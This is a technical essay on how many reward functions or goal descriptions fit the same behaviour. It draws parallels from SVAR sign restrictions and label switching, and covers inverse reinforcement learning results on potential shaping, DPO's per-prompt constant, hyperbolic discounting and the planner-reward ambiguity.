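Arias and colleagues use "label" only for signs. They would count swapping two shocks as an economic change, because "shock 1" would then do something different. If an observer treats "shock 1" as just a name, the swap is a matter of convention. In the example, rotating by 90° swaps the shocks and flips the sign of one. Two descriptions that differ only in their names are therefore connected by a continuous path of substantively different models. The two-goal mixture has no such path.

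### A restriction hidden in a normalisation

Arias and colleagues developed this theory in response to a dispute. In 2018, the economists Christiane Baumeister and James Hamilton fitted an SVAR to US output, inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate. They gave every rotation equal weight, scaled the central bank's shock so that it raised the interest rate by 0.25 percentage points, and found that output was more likely to rise than fall. This worried them because they "did not impose any sign restrictions at all". They blamed the equal weighting, which many other researchers had also used. According to Arias and colleagues, the criticism cast doubt on nearly a hundred prominent studies.

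But scaling the shock to have an effect of *plus* 0.25 fixes its sign as well as its size. When Arias and colleagues fixed only the shock's variance, the estimated response of output was centred on zero, with symmetric uncertainty bands. When they also required the interest rate to rise, the positive response returned almost unchanged. They also showed that this positive response depends on a correlation in the data. The response was lopsided when the covariance between surprises in the interest rate and output was at its estimated value of 0.05, and became symmetric when they set the covariance to zero.

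The two-variable example shows the same effect. If θ is equally likely to be any angle, shock 1 raises output half of the time. Requiring shock 1 to raise the interest rate limits θ to angles between −90° and 90°. Within that range, output rises at every angle above −45°, which is three quarters of the range. If the covariance in Σ were zero, the share would still be half.

The sign restriction may not be the only source of the problem. Flipping the sign doesn't alter the change in output per point on the interest rate, so in the example that change is positive for three quarters of rotations with or without the restriction. The symmetric version averages over rate rises and rate cuts, so its symmetry isn't evidence about the effect of a rate rise. The three-quarters figure comes from the correlation and the equal weighting of rotations, and the data can't justify any particular weighting.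 On the data alone, a rate rise could raise or lower output.

Arias and colleagues propose a normalisation that sets the effect to plus or minus 0.25, so that researchers who want to fix the sign have to do so openly. The same precaution would help with inferred goals. An observer might scale an AI's reward so that completing the assigned task is worth 1. This sets the unit of reward, but it also assumes that the AI wants to complete the task. The model could not represent an AI that was indifferent to the task or wanted to avoid it.

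### Isolated solutions that disagree

The discrete ambiguities in this section have been harmless so far, but suppose the economist in the two-variable example learns from another source that shock 1 raises the interest rate by exactly 1. Then 2 cos θ = 1, so θ is either 60° or −60°. The continuous family has shrunk to two isolated points, and the rank test passes at both. But shock 1 raises output by 1.37 at one point and lowers it by 0.37 at the other. A sign convention can't help, because the interest rate rises at both points.

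Bacchiocchi and Kitagawa (2025) study models of this kind in *Locally- but not Globally-identified SVARs*. In their two-variable example, the first shock moves the second variable by either about 0.07 or about −0.35. They explain that the possible values of (cos θ, sin θ) lie on a circle, and that knowing one effect restricts them to a straight line. The line usually crosses the circle twice or misses it, and if it misses, the data refute the assumption. If the known effect is zero, the line passes through the centre, so the two crossing points differ only in sign. A convention then settles the matter, but it may not do so for any other known effect.

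Bacchiocchi and Kitagawa show that a model with n variables has at most 2ⁿ solutions if the restrictions let the researcher solve for one shock at a time, and at most 2 to the power n(n + 1)/2 otherwise. For three variables, these limits are 8 and 64, before sign conventions remove some solutions. Researchers commonly report whichever solution their optimiser finds, but in a small model of monetary policy, Bacchiocchi and Kitagawa found that different solutions could lead to contradictory conclusions.

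Bacchiocchi and Kitagawa also give a case in which the ambiguity looks like a matter of names. If the variances of the shocks change at a known date and their effects don't, the data can separate the shocks completely, apart from their signs and order, as long as each variance changes by a different factor. The researcher then inspects the shocks and decides which one is monetary policy. When they did this for two periods of US history, one with volatile inflation and one without, two of the shocks had the features they expected of monetary policy. Although swapping "shock 1" and "shock 2" would have been harmless, choosing which of them to call "monetary policy" mattered because that name implies a prediction about what happens when the central bank acts.

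They report every solution that fits the data. For each plausible value of the quantities that the data identify, they compute all the solutions, in some cases by solving a system of polynomial equations. They then summarize the results in two ways. The Bayesian summary gives each solution equal weight and shows the resulting distribution, which can have several peaks. The peaks' relative heights come from the weights, and more data won't change them. The other summary avoids weights by collecting all the solutions into a confidence set, which can consist of separate intervals. A single range from the lowest solution to the highest would be simpler but would hide the gaps between the intervals.

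When the question has several parts, such as how output responds in each of the next twenty quarters, we can either list the possible answers for each quarter separately or follow each solution through all twenty. Following each solution can give wider intervals, but it shows which answers belong together. In the case of goals, suppose one candidate goal implies that an AI will refuse request A and accept request B, and another implies the reverse. Listing the possibilities for each request separately would suggest that the AI might accept both, which neither candidate allows.

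### How a legitimate convention can do damage

A convention can pass the test and still cause problems when the observer estimates the goal from limited data. A common problem is *label switching*, in which an algorithm changes which component it calls "goal 1" while it is running. *Label switching in mixture models*, part of the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, notes that a mixture with K components has K! equally good solutions, one for each way of naming them, so eight goals give 40,320. Label switching makes averages meaningless, as in the earlier example, and it also undermines common checks of whether the algorithm has run long enough, because those checks rely on the same averages.

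The manual advises trusting only inferences that don't depend on the names, such as the probability of the next observation. A popular alternative is to impose an order, for example by requiring goal 1 to have the higher probability of going left. This works well if the goals are clearly different, but if they are similar, the constraint hides some of the uncertainty about them. It also makes some questions impossible to answer. For example, the probability that goal 2 is the more left-leaning, estimated from the constrained samples, will always be zero.

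The choice of ordering also matters. Hamilton, Waggoner and Zha (2007), in *Normalization in Econometrics*, warn that a poor normalisation can produce distributions with several peaks, disconnected confidence intervals and very misleading descriptions of the uncertainty. They propose placing the boundary of the allowed region where the model is locally unidentified.

The two-goal agent shows why. One rule calls the more left-leaning goal "goal 1", so its boundary is at p = q, where the two goals behave identically and the model is unidentified. Another rule calls the more frequent goal "goal 1", so its boundary is at w = 0.5, where the model has no such problem. If the agent pursues the left-leaning goal in 52% of episodes, and estimates from different samples range from 45% to 59%, then under the second rule "goal 1" is the left-leaning goal in some samples and the other goal in the rest.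 Its estimated probability of going left is near 0.9 in the first group and near 0.2 in the second, with nothing in between. The observer might conclude that the data barely constrain either goal, when they constrain both quite well. The first rule avoids this. But if the observer wants to know what the more frequent goal is, two separate intervals are an accurate answer, because the data haven't settled which goal is more frequent.

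Continuous conventions have a similar weakness. One way to remove the arbitrary scale of a reward is to divide by one of the weights, for example by setting the depot's weight to 1 and measuring the charger's against it. This fails for a robot that cares only about the charger and works badly for any robot close to that. Charger weights of 100 and 200 look very different, but if we plot each robot's two weights as a direction, the directions are only 0.3 degrees apart. Gao shows that such a convention can make estimates appear to diverge when their directions are converging. Researchers often respond by capping the remaining weights, but this is an assumption about the robot, because it excludes every robot whose interest in the depot is small enough. Gao prefers to scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, which treats all directions alike and needs no cap.

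The problem also arises in Arias and colleagues' work, since fixing the size of the central bank's effect on the interest rate means dividing by that effect. For two of their three ways of weighting the possibilities, they had to exclude shocks that typically move the rate by less than a minimum they had to choose. Raising this minimum from 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points made their uncertainty bands noticeably narrower, so the width of the bands depended partly on that choice.

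### Checking the claim "the model's main goal is X"

Suppose a team fits several hidden goals to an AI's behaviour and reports that "the model's main goal is X". The following questions, which extend Gao's shorter checklist, help determine how much of that claim is about the AI.

1. What will people use the claim for? If they only want a summary of what the AI did in the tests, any description that fits will do. If they want to know what it will do when X conflicts with an instruction, they need to compare what the different descriptions predict.

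2. Which changes to the description fit equally well? The team should list changes of name, sign, unit and zero point, any way of blending the goals into one another, and any separate solutions that the search found.

3. Does "main" depend on a convention? If it means "pursued in the most episodes", it survives a change of names. If it means "has the largest weight", it may not survive a change of units. A robot might get a reward of 2 per parcel and 0.1 per percentage point of battery charge, which makes parcels look like its main goal. Measured per full charge, the battery's weight is 10, and the order reverses. In either case, the robot would give up five parcels for a full charge, so the team should report that instead.

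4. Does the name "X" make a prediction? "Goal 1" doesn't, but "pleasing the user" does. If the team chose the name after inspecting the fitted goals, it should check whether another of them fits the name equally well, as two shocks did in the monetary policy study.

5. Do all the remaining candidates give the same answer to the question people are asking? If they do, the team can choose whichever convention is easiest to estimate and explain. If they don't, it should report each candidate together with the answer it implies.

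## Finding every reward function that fits one policy

A team can rarely be sure that it has found every description that fits an AI's behaviour. The standard models of choice are an exception. In these models, an observer who knows the environment, the discount factor, how the agent chooses and its exact policy can write down every reward function that would produce that policy, because researchers have worked out the whole equivalence class.

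### The family for a noisy agent

Take an agent with an entropy bonus, and let V(s) be the value it places on being in state s, which is (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, b)). Its choice rule can then be written as

π(a|s) = exp(β (Q(s, a) − V(s)))

Taking logarithms gives Q(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s). But Q(s, a) is also the reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, so

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state)

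The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that V could be any function that assigns a number to each state. For each such function v, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and has v as its value function.

To see why, we can build a reward from some v and put it back into the agent's calculation. Action a in state s is then worth (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s). Because the agent's probabilities add up to 1, the value of the state is v(s), as we assumed. In the earlier count of ten states and four actions, the ten missing numbers are the values of v, one for each state.

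Consider a world with two states, A and B. In each state the agent can stay or go to the other one, and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose β = 1, and the agent goes 80% of the time in A and stays 90% of the time in B. Here are two of the rewards that fit:

| | v = 0 in both states | v = 0 in A, 10 in B |
|---|---|---|
| **A, stay** | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| **A, go** | −0.22 | −9.22 |
| **B, stay** | −0.11 | 0.89 |
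| **B, go** | −2.30 | 7.70 |

In the first column, the agent goes to B because going is the less unpleasant of the two actions. In the second column, the trip has a reward of −9.22, but the agent makes it because being in B is worth 10. We can't tell from behaviour whether an agent takes an action for its immediate reward or for what comes later, and Cao and colleagues regard this as the basic difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning. They also note that many popular methods implicitly set v to a constant, which amounts to assuming that the agent is short-sighted.

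The theorem requires only that the agent sometimes takes each action. For every choice of v, some reward then fits the agent's behaviour perfectly, even if that behaviour serves no purpose. So finding a reward that fits is not evidence that the agent has a goal.

### Potential shaping

Two members of this family, built from v and w, differ by v(s) − w(s), minus the discounted expected value of the same difference in the next state. If we write Φ for v − w, the second reward is the first one plus

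γ × (expected Φ of the next state) − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, and Φ is called the potential. For a noisy agent in a fixed environment, with rewards that depend on the state and action, potential shaping is the only ambiguity. Kang traces this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for their own model of choice. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to very general spaces of states and actions. In those spaces, the reward can also take any value on events that never happen under the agent's policy.

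When a program fits a reward function to behaviour, the ambiguity appears as a ridge in the likelihood, with one dimension per state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that the likelihood is exactly constant along this ridge, and adds a normalisation to select one reward function on it.

Shaping leaves behaviour alone because the adjustments cancel along any route. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, they add up to

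(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

The value of every route from the same starting state therefore changes by the same amount, so the agent has no reason to choose a different route.

Suppose now that the agent in the two-state world is optimal and gets a reward of 1 for staying in B and 0 for everything else. We put a potential of 10 on B and 0 on A:

| | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original Q | Shaped Q |
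|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A, stay** | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| **A, go** | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| **B, stay** | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **B, go** | 0 | −10 | 8.1 | −1.9 |

Both agents go to B and stay there. Someone who saw only the shaped reward would probably say that the agent enjoys travelling to B, hates leaving and doesn't care about being there, while someone who saw only the original would say that it just wants to be in B.

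The two rewards do rank the two states differently as places to start. B is worth 10 under the original reward and 0 under the shaped reward, while A is worth 9 under both. Neither agent ever chooses where it starts, so we can't infer from the policy which starting state is better.

### What other kinds of data leave open

Skalse and colleagues list the transformations of the reward that leave each kind of data unchanged. Their rewards can depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action, which introduces a second ambiguity that they call *S′-redistribution*. If an action leads to heads or tails with equal probability, a reward of 1 either way has the same average as 0 for heads and 2 for tails, or 100 for heads and −98 for tails. The agent responds only to the average, so its policy is the same in all three cases. The reward for an impossible transition can take any value.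 For both Boltzmann agents and agents with an entropy bonus, the policy determines the reward up to exactly these two ambiguities, potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

If the observer knows β, they can infer the scale of a noisy agent's rewards from its behaviour. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, which makes the agent visibly more consistent. An optimal agent is already perfectly consistent, so its behaviour can't reveal the scale.

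Many different reward functions can make the same actions optimal. Skalse and colleagues show that two reward functions have the same optimal actions exactly when we can turn one into the other in two steps. First, we assign any value Ψ(s) to each state s. Then we choose new rewards so that the expected reward plus the discounted expected Ψ of the next state equals Ψ(s) for every action that was optimal under the old rewards, and is less than Ψ(s), by any amount, for every other action.

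In the two-state world, we could set Ψ to 0 in both states and give the optimal actions, going from A and staying in B, a reward of 0. The other two actions can have any negative rewards, such as −1 and −1,000. The rewards that fit the noisy agent's policy form a two-dimensional plane in the four-dimensional space of possible rewards. Those that fit the optimal agent's policy fill a four-dimensional region, so any small enough change to the reward leaves that policy unchanged.

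Even this assumes that the observer sees the agent's whole policy, including every action that ties for best. An observer who only watches the agent act learns nothing directly about states the agent avoids. If the optimal agent starts in B, it never visits A, so A could have almost any reward too low to make leaving B worthwhile.

We can learn more about a reward function from people's judgments about behaviour than from the behaviour itself. Suppose someone chooses between a single step from A to B and doing nothing, with probabilities given by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. Under the original reward both options are worth 0, so they choose each half the time. Under the shaped reward the step is worth 9, so they choose it 99.99% of the time. Comparing short stretches of behaviour like these removes all the ambiguity due to potential shaping, because a short stretch can end before the shaping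 adjustments cancel.

| What the observer has | What remains free |
|---|---|
| Policy of a noisy agent, β known | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Policy of an optimal agent, with all ties shown | Every change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisy comparisons of short stretches | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole histories from the start | Shaping with the same potential on every starting state, and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
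| Error-free comparisons of whole histories | At least all of the above line, and scaling |

Noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones because a noisy judge's error rate shows how much better one option is, while a judge who never makes mistakes reveals only which option is better. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the errors taking exactly the assumed form and on unlimited data.

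### Testing whether an application tolerates the ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f that turns a reward into data, and an application as a function g that turns a reward into whatever the user wants to compute. The application tolerates the ambiguity of the data if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all rewards R₁ and R₂

This is the same condition that makes a naming convention harmless, but here it applies to a whole type of data and a whole type of use. A researcher can therefore check it before collecting any data.

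Suppose someone wants to learn a reward from a noisy agent and then train a robot to behave optimally in the same environment. The data don't reveal how the reward has been shaped or redistributed, but neither change affects which policies are optimal, so the plan still works. Comparisons of short stretches of behaviour may not be enough, even if they contain no errors. They may show that a reward of 10 is better than 4 and that 4 is better than 0, but a robot choosing between a certain 4 and a coin toss for 10 or 0 also needs to know how large the gaps are.

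If the robot's training may stop short of the optimum, the learned reward needs to rank all policies correctly, not just pick out the best one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a noisy agent's policy determines this ranking, while an optimal agent's policy does so only in tiny worlds and a few special cases.

The two-state rewards with penalties of 1 and 1,000 for mistakes show how badly the ranking can go wrong. Suppose two robots start in A, and the penalty is 1 for staying in A and 1,000 for leaving B. The robot that always stays gets a total of −10, while the one that always goes gets about −4,737. If we swap the penalties, the totals become −10,000 and about −4.7. The same policy is optimal in both cases, but the ranking of the two imperfect robots reverses.

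### When the environment changes

Researchers usually want a reward rather than a policy so they can predict what the agent will do in a new environment. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people's decision rules change when their circumstances do, so a record of past decisions can't predict the effect of a new government policy.

Suppose someone rewires the two-state world so that in A, "go" returns the agent to A and "stay" takes it to B. Nothing changes in B. The agent with the original reward now chooses "stay" in A, which is worth 9, over "go", which is worth 8.1. If the shaped rewards remain attached to the same states and actions, the agent with those rewards still chooses "go", which is worth 90 against 63.9. It would now leave B if it started there. Its reward of 9 for "go" used to make up for the low rewards in B, but now the agent can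 collect the 9 at every step in A without going to B.

Before the change, the two agents could not be told apart by their behaviour, but now one heads for B while the other avoids it. So a continuous ambiguity that was conventional for predicting behaviour has become substantive.

The outcome would be different if the shaped reward were attached to the move from A to B, whichever action caused it. The action that led to B would then earn the 9, and both agents would choose "stay". Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this form of shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the dynamics, as long as the discount factor is the same. But the observer can't rely on this, because letting rewards depend on the next state also allows redistribution. In the old world "stay" never led from A to B, so the reward for that transition could have been anything.

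Skalse and Abate give an example of redistribution on a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right is equally likely to land directly to the right or on either of the two neighbouring diagonals. One reward function might give 1 for each outcome, and another might give −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1. If the grid stops being slippery, moving right earns 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

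When rewards attach to states and actions, a single equation decides whether two shaped rewards remain equivalent under new dynamics. They do if there is some potential Ψ such that, for every state and action,

γ × (old expected Φ) − Φ(s) = γ × (new expected Ψ) − Ψ(s)

In other words, we must be able to rewrite the old shaping as shaping in the new world. Cao and colleagues use a slightly more general form of this condition to work out when a second environment could provide extra data. In the rewired two-state world, the equivalence holds only if Φ is the same in A and B, in which case the shaping just adds a constant to every reward. Such a restriction is typical because the condition imposes one equation for each state and action but has only one unknown for each state.

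Some changes are safe for rewards that differ only by shaping, but not for rewards that merely share the same optimal actions:

| Change | Rewards that differ by shaping | Rewards that share only their optimal actions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts in a different state | Still equivalent | Still equivalent |
| The agent becomes more or less reliable | Still equivalent | Can come apart |
| Someone blocks one of the actions | Still equivalent | Can come apart |
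| An action leads to a different state | Can come apart | Can come apart |
| The discount factor changes | Can come apart | Can come apart |
| Someone sets a deadline | Can come apart | Can come apart |

Blocking an action shows why the columns differ. If an agent can't take its favourite action, its next choice depends on how it ranks the others. A noisy agent has already revealed that ranking by how often it chose each one, but an optimal agent hasn't.

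Another example from Skalse and Abate shows the effect of the discount factor. It has three states, and the agent can go from the first to the last either directly or through the middle one. Suppose the direct route gives a reward of 5 and the detour gives none. If γ = 0.9, a potential of 100 on the middle state adds 90 for entering it and subtracts 100 for leaving it one step later. The two cancel, because the later loss is discounted to 0.9 × 100 = 90. But if the agent starts to discount at 0.8, the loss counts for only 80, so the detour is worth 10 and the agent takes it.

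A deadline leaves the cancellation incomplete. With one step left in the original two-state world, an agent in A with the original reward is indifferent between its actions, while one with the shaped reward prefers "go" by 9. Cao and colleagues show that if an agent has an entropy bonus, its behaviour before a deadline can identify its reward up to a constant. The reward must stay the same over time, the observer must know any final payoff, and the agent must have enough different ways to divide its time between states. In the two-state world, a deadline of two steps is enough.

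Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1. They prove that when rewards depend on the next state, two rewards that were equivalent in the old environment can be at distance 1 in the new one, even if the dynamics changed only slightly and in a single state. The same is true after any change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions have no effect on which state comes next.

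These worst cases rely on potentials of unlimited size. In the three-state example, the detour's value shifts by the potential times the change in the discount factor. If the observer had good reason to think the potential was at most 10, the shift would be at most 1, and the agent would still take the direct route. How much transfers also depends on how similar the two environments are. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each environment by the directions in which a change of reward would affect the agent's policy. A learned reward transfers when the directions that matter in the new environment overlap enough with those revealed in the old one.

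### One free constant per prompt

Language models provide a simpler version of the same ambiguity. Developers often tune a model to earn a high reward while charging it a penalty for straying from a *reference model*, which is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. If x is the prompt, y is the response and λ is the strength of the penalty, the model maximises

expected r(x, y) − λ × (average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x))

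The entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference model chooses uniformly at random. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution, in which the tuned model's probability is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ), and rearrange it to get

r(x, y) = λ log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + λ log Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. It depends on the unknown reward, so we can't compute it from the two models' probabilities. Those probabilities therefore determine the reward only up to one free constant for each prompt.

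Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and the tuned model gives them 90% and 10%. With λ = 1, the rewards could be 0.59 and −1.61, or 100.59 and 98.39. The observer learns only that the first response's reward is 2.2 higher than the second's.

For many purposes, the constant can be chosen by convention. Rafailov and colleagues use the standard model of human comparisons, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the comparisons nor the tuned model, so the data's ambiguity doesn't matter for this application. Their training method uses this freedom to set the constant to zero and tune the model directly on the comparisons, without first fitting a separate reward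 model.

This convention also sets the value of every prompt to zero, once we include the penalty. That is harmless when someone else chooses the prompts, but not if the model can influence which prompts arise, because its goal might then include a preference between them.

For example, one opening reply might lead the user to ask for help with code, and another to ask for advice about a relationship. Suppose both replies earn the same immediate reward and are equally likely under the reference model. If the two follow-up prompts have the same value, an agent that plans over the whole conversation chooses each reply half the time. If the second prompt's value is higher by 3, with λ = 1 and no discounting, the agent chooses the second reply about twenty times as often as the first. These two agents could still give identical distributions of answers to each follow-up prompt when it is asked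 on its own as the final question.

The difference between the constants is thus a potential on prompts, much like the potential on B. This causes a practical problem in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024). Z depends on the current state, so the constants no longer cancel when the method compares conversations that pass through different states.

The constant also matters for some kinds of training data. When a person scores each response instead of choosing between two, the scores provide information about the level of the reward as well as differences in it. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) explains that a method trained on single responses therefore has to learn a value for each prompt, which a method trained on pairs can ignore.

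This doesn't imply that a model tuned on single replies tries to steer conversations, since its training gave it no reward for doing so. But if developers reuse the recovered reward to train an agent over long conversations, then by setting every constant to zero they are choosing which conversations the agent should prefer. The formula also assumes that tuning reached the exact optimum, and experiments would have to show whether it works well enough on real models.

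### Agents that discount in other ways

All the results so far assume exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same factor. People often seem to use something closer to *hyperbolic* discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies how this affects the ambiguity.

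They use the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home at any point 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it looks better than going home. But once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

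The word "optimal" is therefore ambiguous for this person. A *resolute* agent sticks to its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises. A *naïve* agent makes the best plan at each moment without expecting to change its mind, so it buys the membership and then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees the reversal, so it never buys the membership. With exponential discounting, all three would behave the same way.

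For noisy versions of the naïve and sophisticated agents, Skalse and Abate show that the family of fitting rewards still has one free number per state, but no longer has a simple formula. Ordinary shaping adjusts only the rewards for entering and leaving a state. With other kinds of discounting, the adjustment can change rewards from earlier steps too, and the observer has to work it out step by step from the end of the episode. The exact family for the resolute agent is still unknown, because that agent's behaviour in a state can depend on when it gets there.

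Here are two rewards that produce the same behaviour in a noisy naïve agent with k = 1. The first is the original, and the second comes from putting a potential of 40 on the final state, where the agent enjoys the benefits:

| | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Buy the membership** | −1 | 1 |
| **Exercise** | −16 | 4 |
| **Enjoy the benefits** | 30 | −10 |
| **Go home** | 0 | 0 |

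Ordinary shaping would not need the change to the reward for buying. In both cases, the agent values buying at 1, exercising at −1 and going home at 0. With β = 1, it buys 73% of the time and, after buying, exercises 27% of the time.

If such a person weren't so impatient, their behaviour would depend on which reward they had. With exponential discounting at γ = 0.9, someone with the first reward would join and exercise. Someone with the second would join and go home, because they find exercise mildly pleasant but its after-effects bad. Only the person with the first reward is procrastinating, even though both have the same policy.

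Skalse and Abate prove that this problem almost always arises in environments where every episode ends and the agent has some control over where it goes. Every reward in such an environment has an equivalent that leads to a different optimal policy under exponential discounting with factor γ, unless γ equals the weight the agent gives to a reward one step away. In the gym example that weight is a half. An observer who knows exactly how the person discounts can still predict what they will do in the same situation, but not what they would do if they were more patient.

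## When the agent's competence and beliefs are also unknown

To work out which rewards fit the gym-goer's behaviour, an observer must know how that person discounts future rewards, how noisy their choices are and whether they foresee changing their mind. With most people and most AI systems, the observer has to infer these things from the same behaviour they are using to infer the goal.

### A goal and a planner

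In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent as a *planner* p and a reward function R. The planner is whatever turns the reward into a policy, including all the agent's skill, biases and blind spots. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

Suppose a customer orders tea every morning and never coffee. They may like tea and be good at getting what they like, or they may like coffee and reliably pick the drink they like least. We can build a backwards explanation like the second one for any agent. Suppose planner p with reward R produces the policy π, so p(R) = π. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of every reward before applying p, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is also π. A perfect maximiser of R therefore behaves exactly like a perfect minimiser of −R,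 even in a new environment.

A noisy version shows that this ambiguity is discrete. If tea is worth r more than coffee to the customer, the log-odds of ordering tea are βr, where β is the customer's reliability. Someone who orders tea 88% of the time has βr ≈ 2, which fits β = 1 and r = 2, β = 2 and r = 1, or β = −1 and r = −2. The solutions form two curves, one with β and r both positive and one with both negative. Moving along either curve trades the size of r against the size of β, but switching curves reverses which drink the customer prefers. The curves don't connect, because any path between them would have to pass through β = 0, where the customer would order each drink half the time.

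A convention that agents always maximise would be enough to predict the next order, but not to work out what a friend should bring the customer as a treat, or what the customer would order if someone corrected their strange way of choosing.

Real agents are only partly competent, so an observer has to allow for mistakes and decide which behaviour is mistaken. Someone who keeps losing at chess, for example, hasn't shown that they want to lose. Calling an agent that always gets the least of R a "minimiser" may seem perverse, since it could simply want −R, but this objection is persuasive only if the agent is perfectly consistent and always will be.

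### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's "no free lunch" result is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. So if the observer puts no restrictions on the planner, behaviour rules out no goals.

This ambiguity also limits how well anyone can serve an agent with unknown goals. Suppose an assistant has to bring a customer either tea or coffee, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1. The largest possible loss is 2, if it brings a drink worth −1 when the other is worth 1. Tossing a coin cuts the worst expected loss to 1, and no policy does better. More generally, whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the maximum, a result Armstrong and Mindermann take from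 earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

The result depends on counting every function from rewards to policies as a possible planner, including one that returns the same policy for every reward. Most observers would consider that planner absurd, and the natural way to exclude such explanations is to prefer simple ones.

### Why simplicity isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest computer program that generates them. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy in one short step, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. But anyone who has the policy can build three pairs from it with very little extra code:

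| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows π | Always 0 | They want nothing and are following a script |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise | They want to do exactly what they do, so they never make mistakes |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise | They always do what they like least |

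These pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit. Reversing the signs of a planner and a reward also takes very little code, so if a sensible description of the customer fits, one with the opposite goal is about equally simple.

A sensible description probably needs a longer program than the policy does. People will pay more for goods after seeing an irrelevant high number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include the size of every such bias. Specifying that planner would also require deciding what counts as a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that these judgments vary between cultures and that some people change their minds after hearing an argument.

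The proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which the conversions are short. In a contrived language, the true pair could be written as the single symbol 0. Even in a reasonable language, pairs that are "about equally simple" can differ greatly in probability. The usual simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit, so a ten-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000. But the sign it favours could depend on whether "maximise" or "minimise" is easier to write in that language, which isn't evidence about the customer.

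Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible descriptions are more complex, but their argument is mostly qualitative. The shortest way to describe someone's behaviour may be to state their goal and how they pursue it. In that case, the sensible pair would be about as short as the policy, but so would the pairs in the table. The observer would then need a reason other than simplicity to choose between them.

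Changing the measure of complexity doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that similar results hold if long running times also count against a program. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table, but it would probably still allow a mixture in which the customer follows a script in some situations and always does what they want in the rest.

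### Adding assumptions about the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about goals or rationality that no one can infer from observation alone. People often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, so they must already share some such assumptions.

The most common approach is to restrict the planner to a small class. Assuming that β is positive removes the whole curve of minimisers. Owain Evans and colleagues instead allowed for particular biases, such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, and inferred them together with the preferences. Their method works only if the agent's actual biases are among those they included.

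Another approach is to look for evidence of mistakes. If a chess player is competing for a large cash prize, we can assume that they want to win, and we can learn from their losses how they go wrong. We can then allow for the same errors when inferring their goals elsewhere. But this assumes that they want the prize and that they plan the same way in other settings. Skalse and Abate report that in 2019 Shah and colleagues tried learning the choice model and the reward in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties.

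The observer could also ask the customer what they wanted. But speech is behaviour too, and a sufficiently strange planner could produce the words "I meant to order coffee" from a different goal. The answer helps only if the observer assumes that what the customer says is a better guide to their goals than what they order.

### When the choice model is slightly wrong

Assuming a narrower class of planners leaves less ambiguity but is more likely to exclude the true planner. Skalse and Abate think some error in the assumed planner is unavoidable outside very narrow domains, because a complete account of how people's preferences produce their behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology. They therefore ask whether a slightly wrong planner leads to a slightly wrong inferred reward or a very wrong one.

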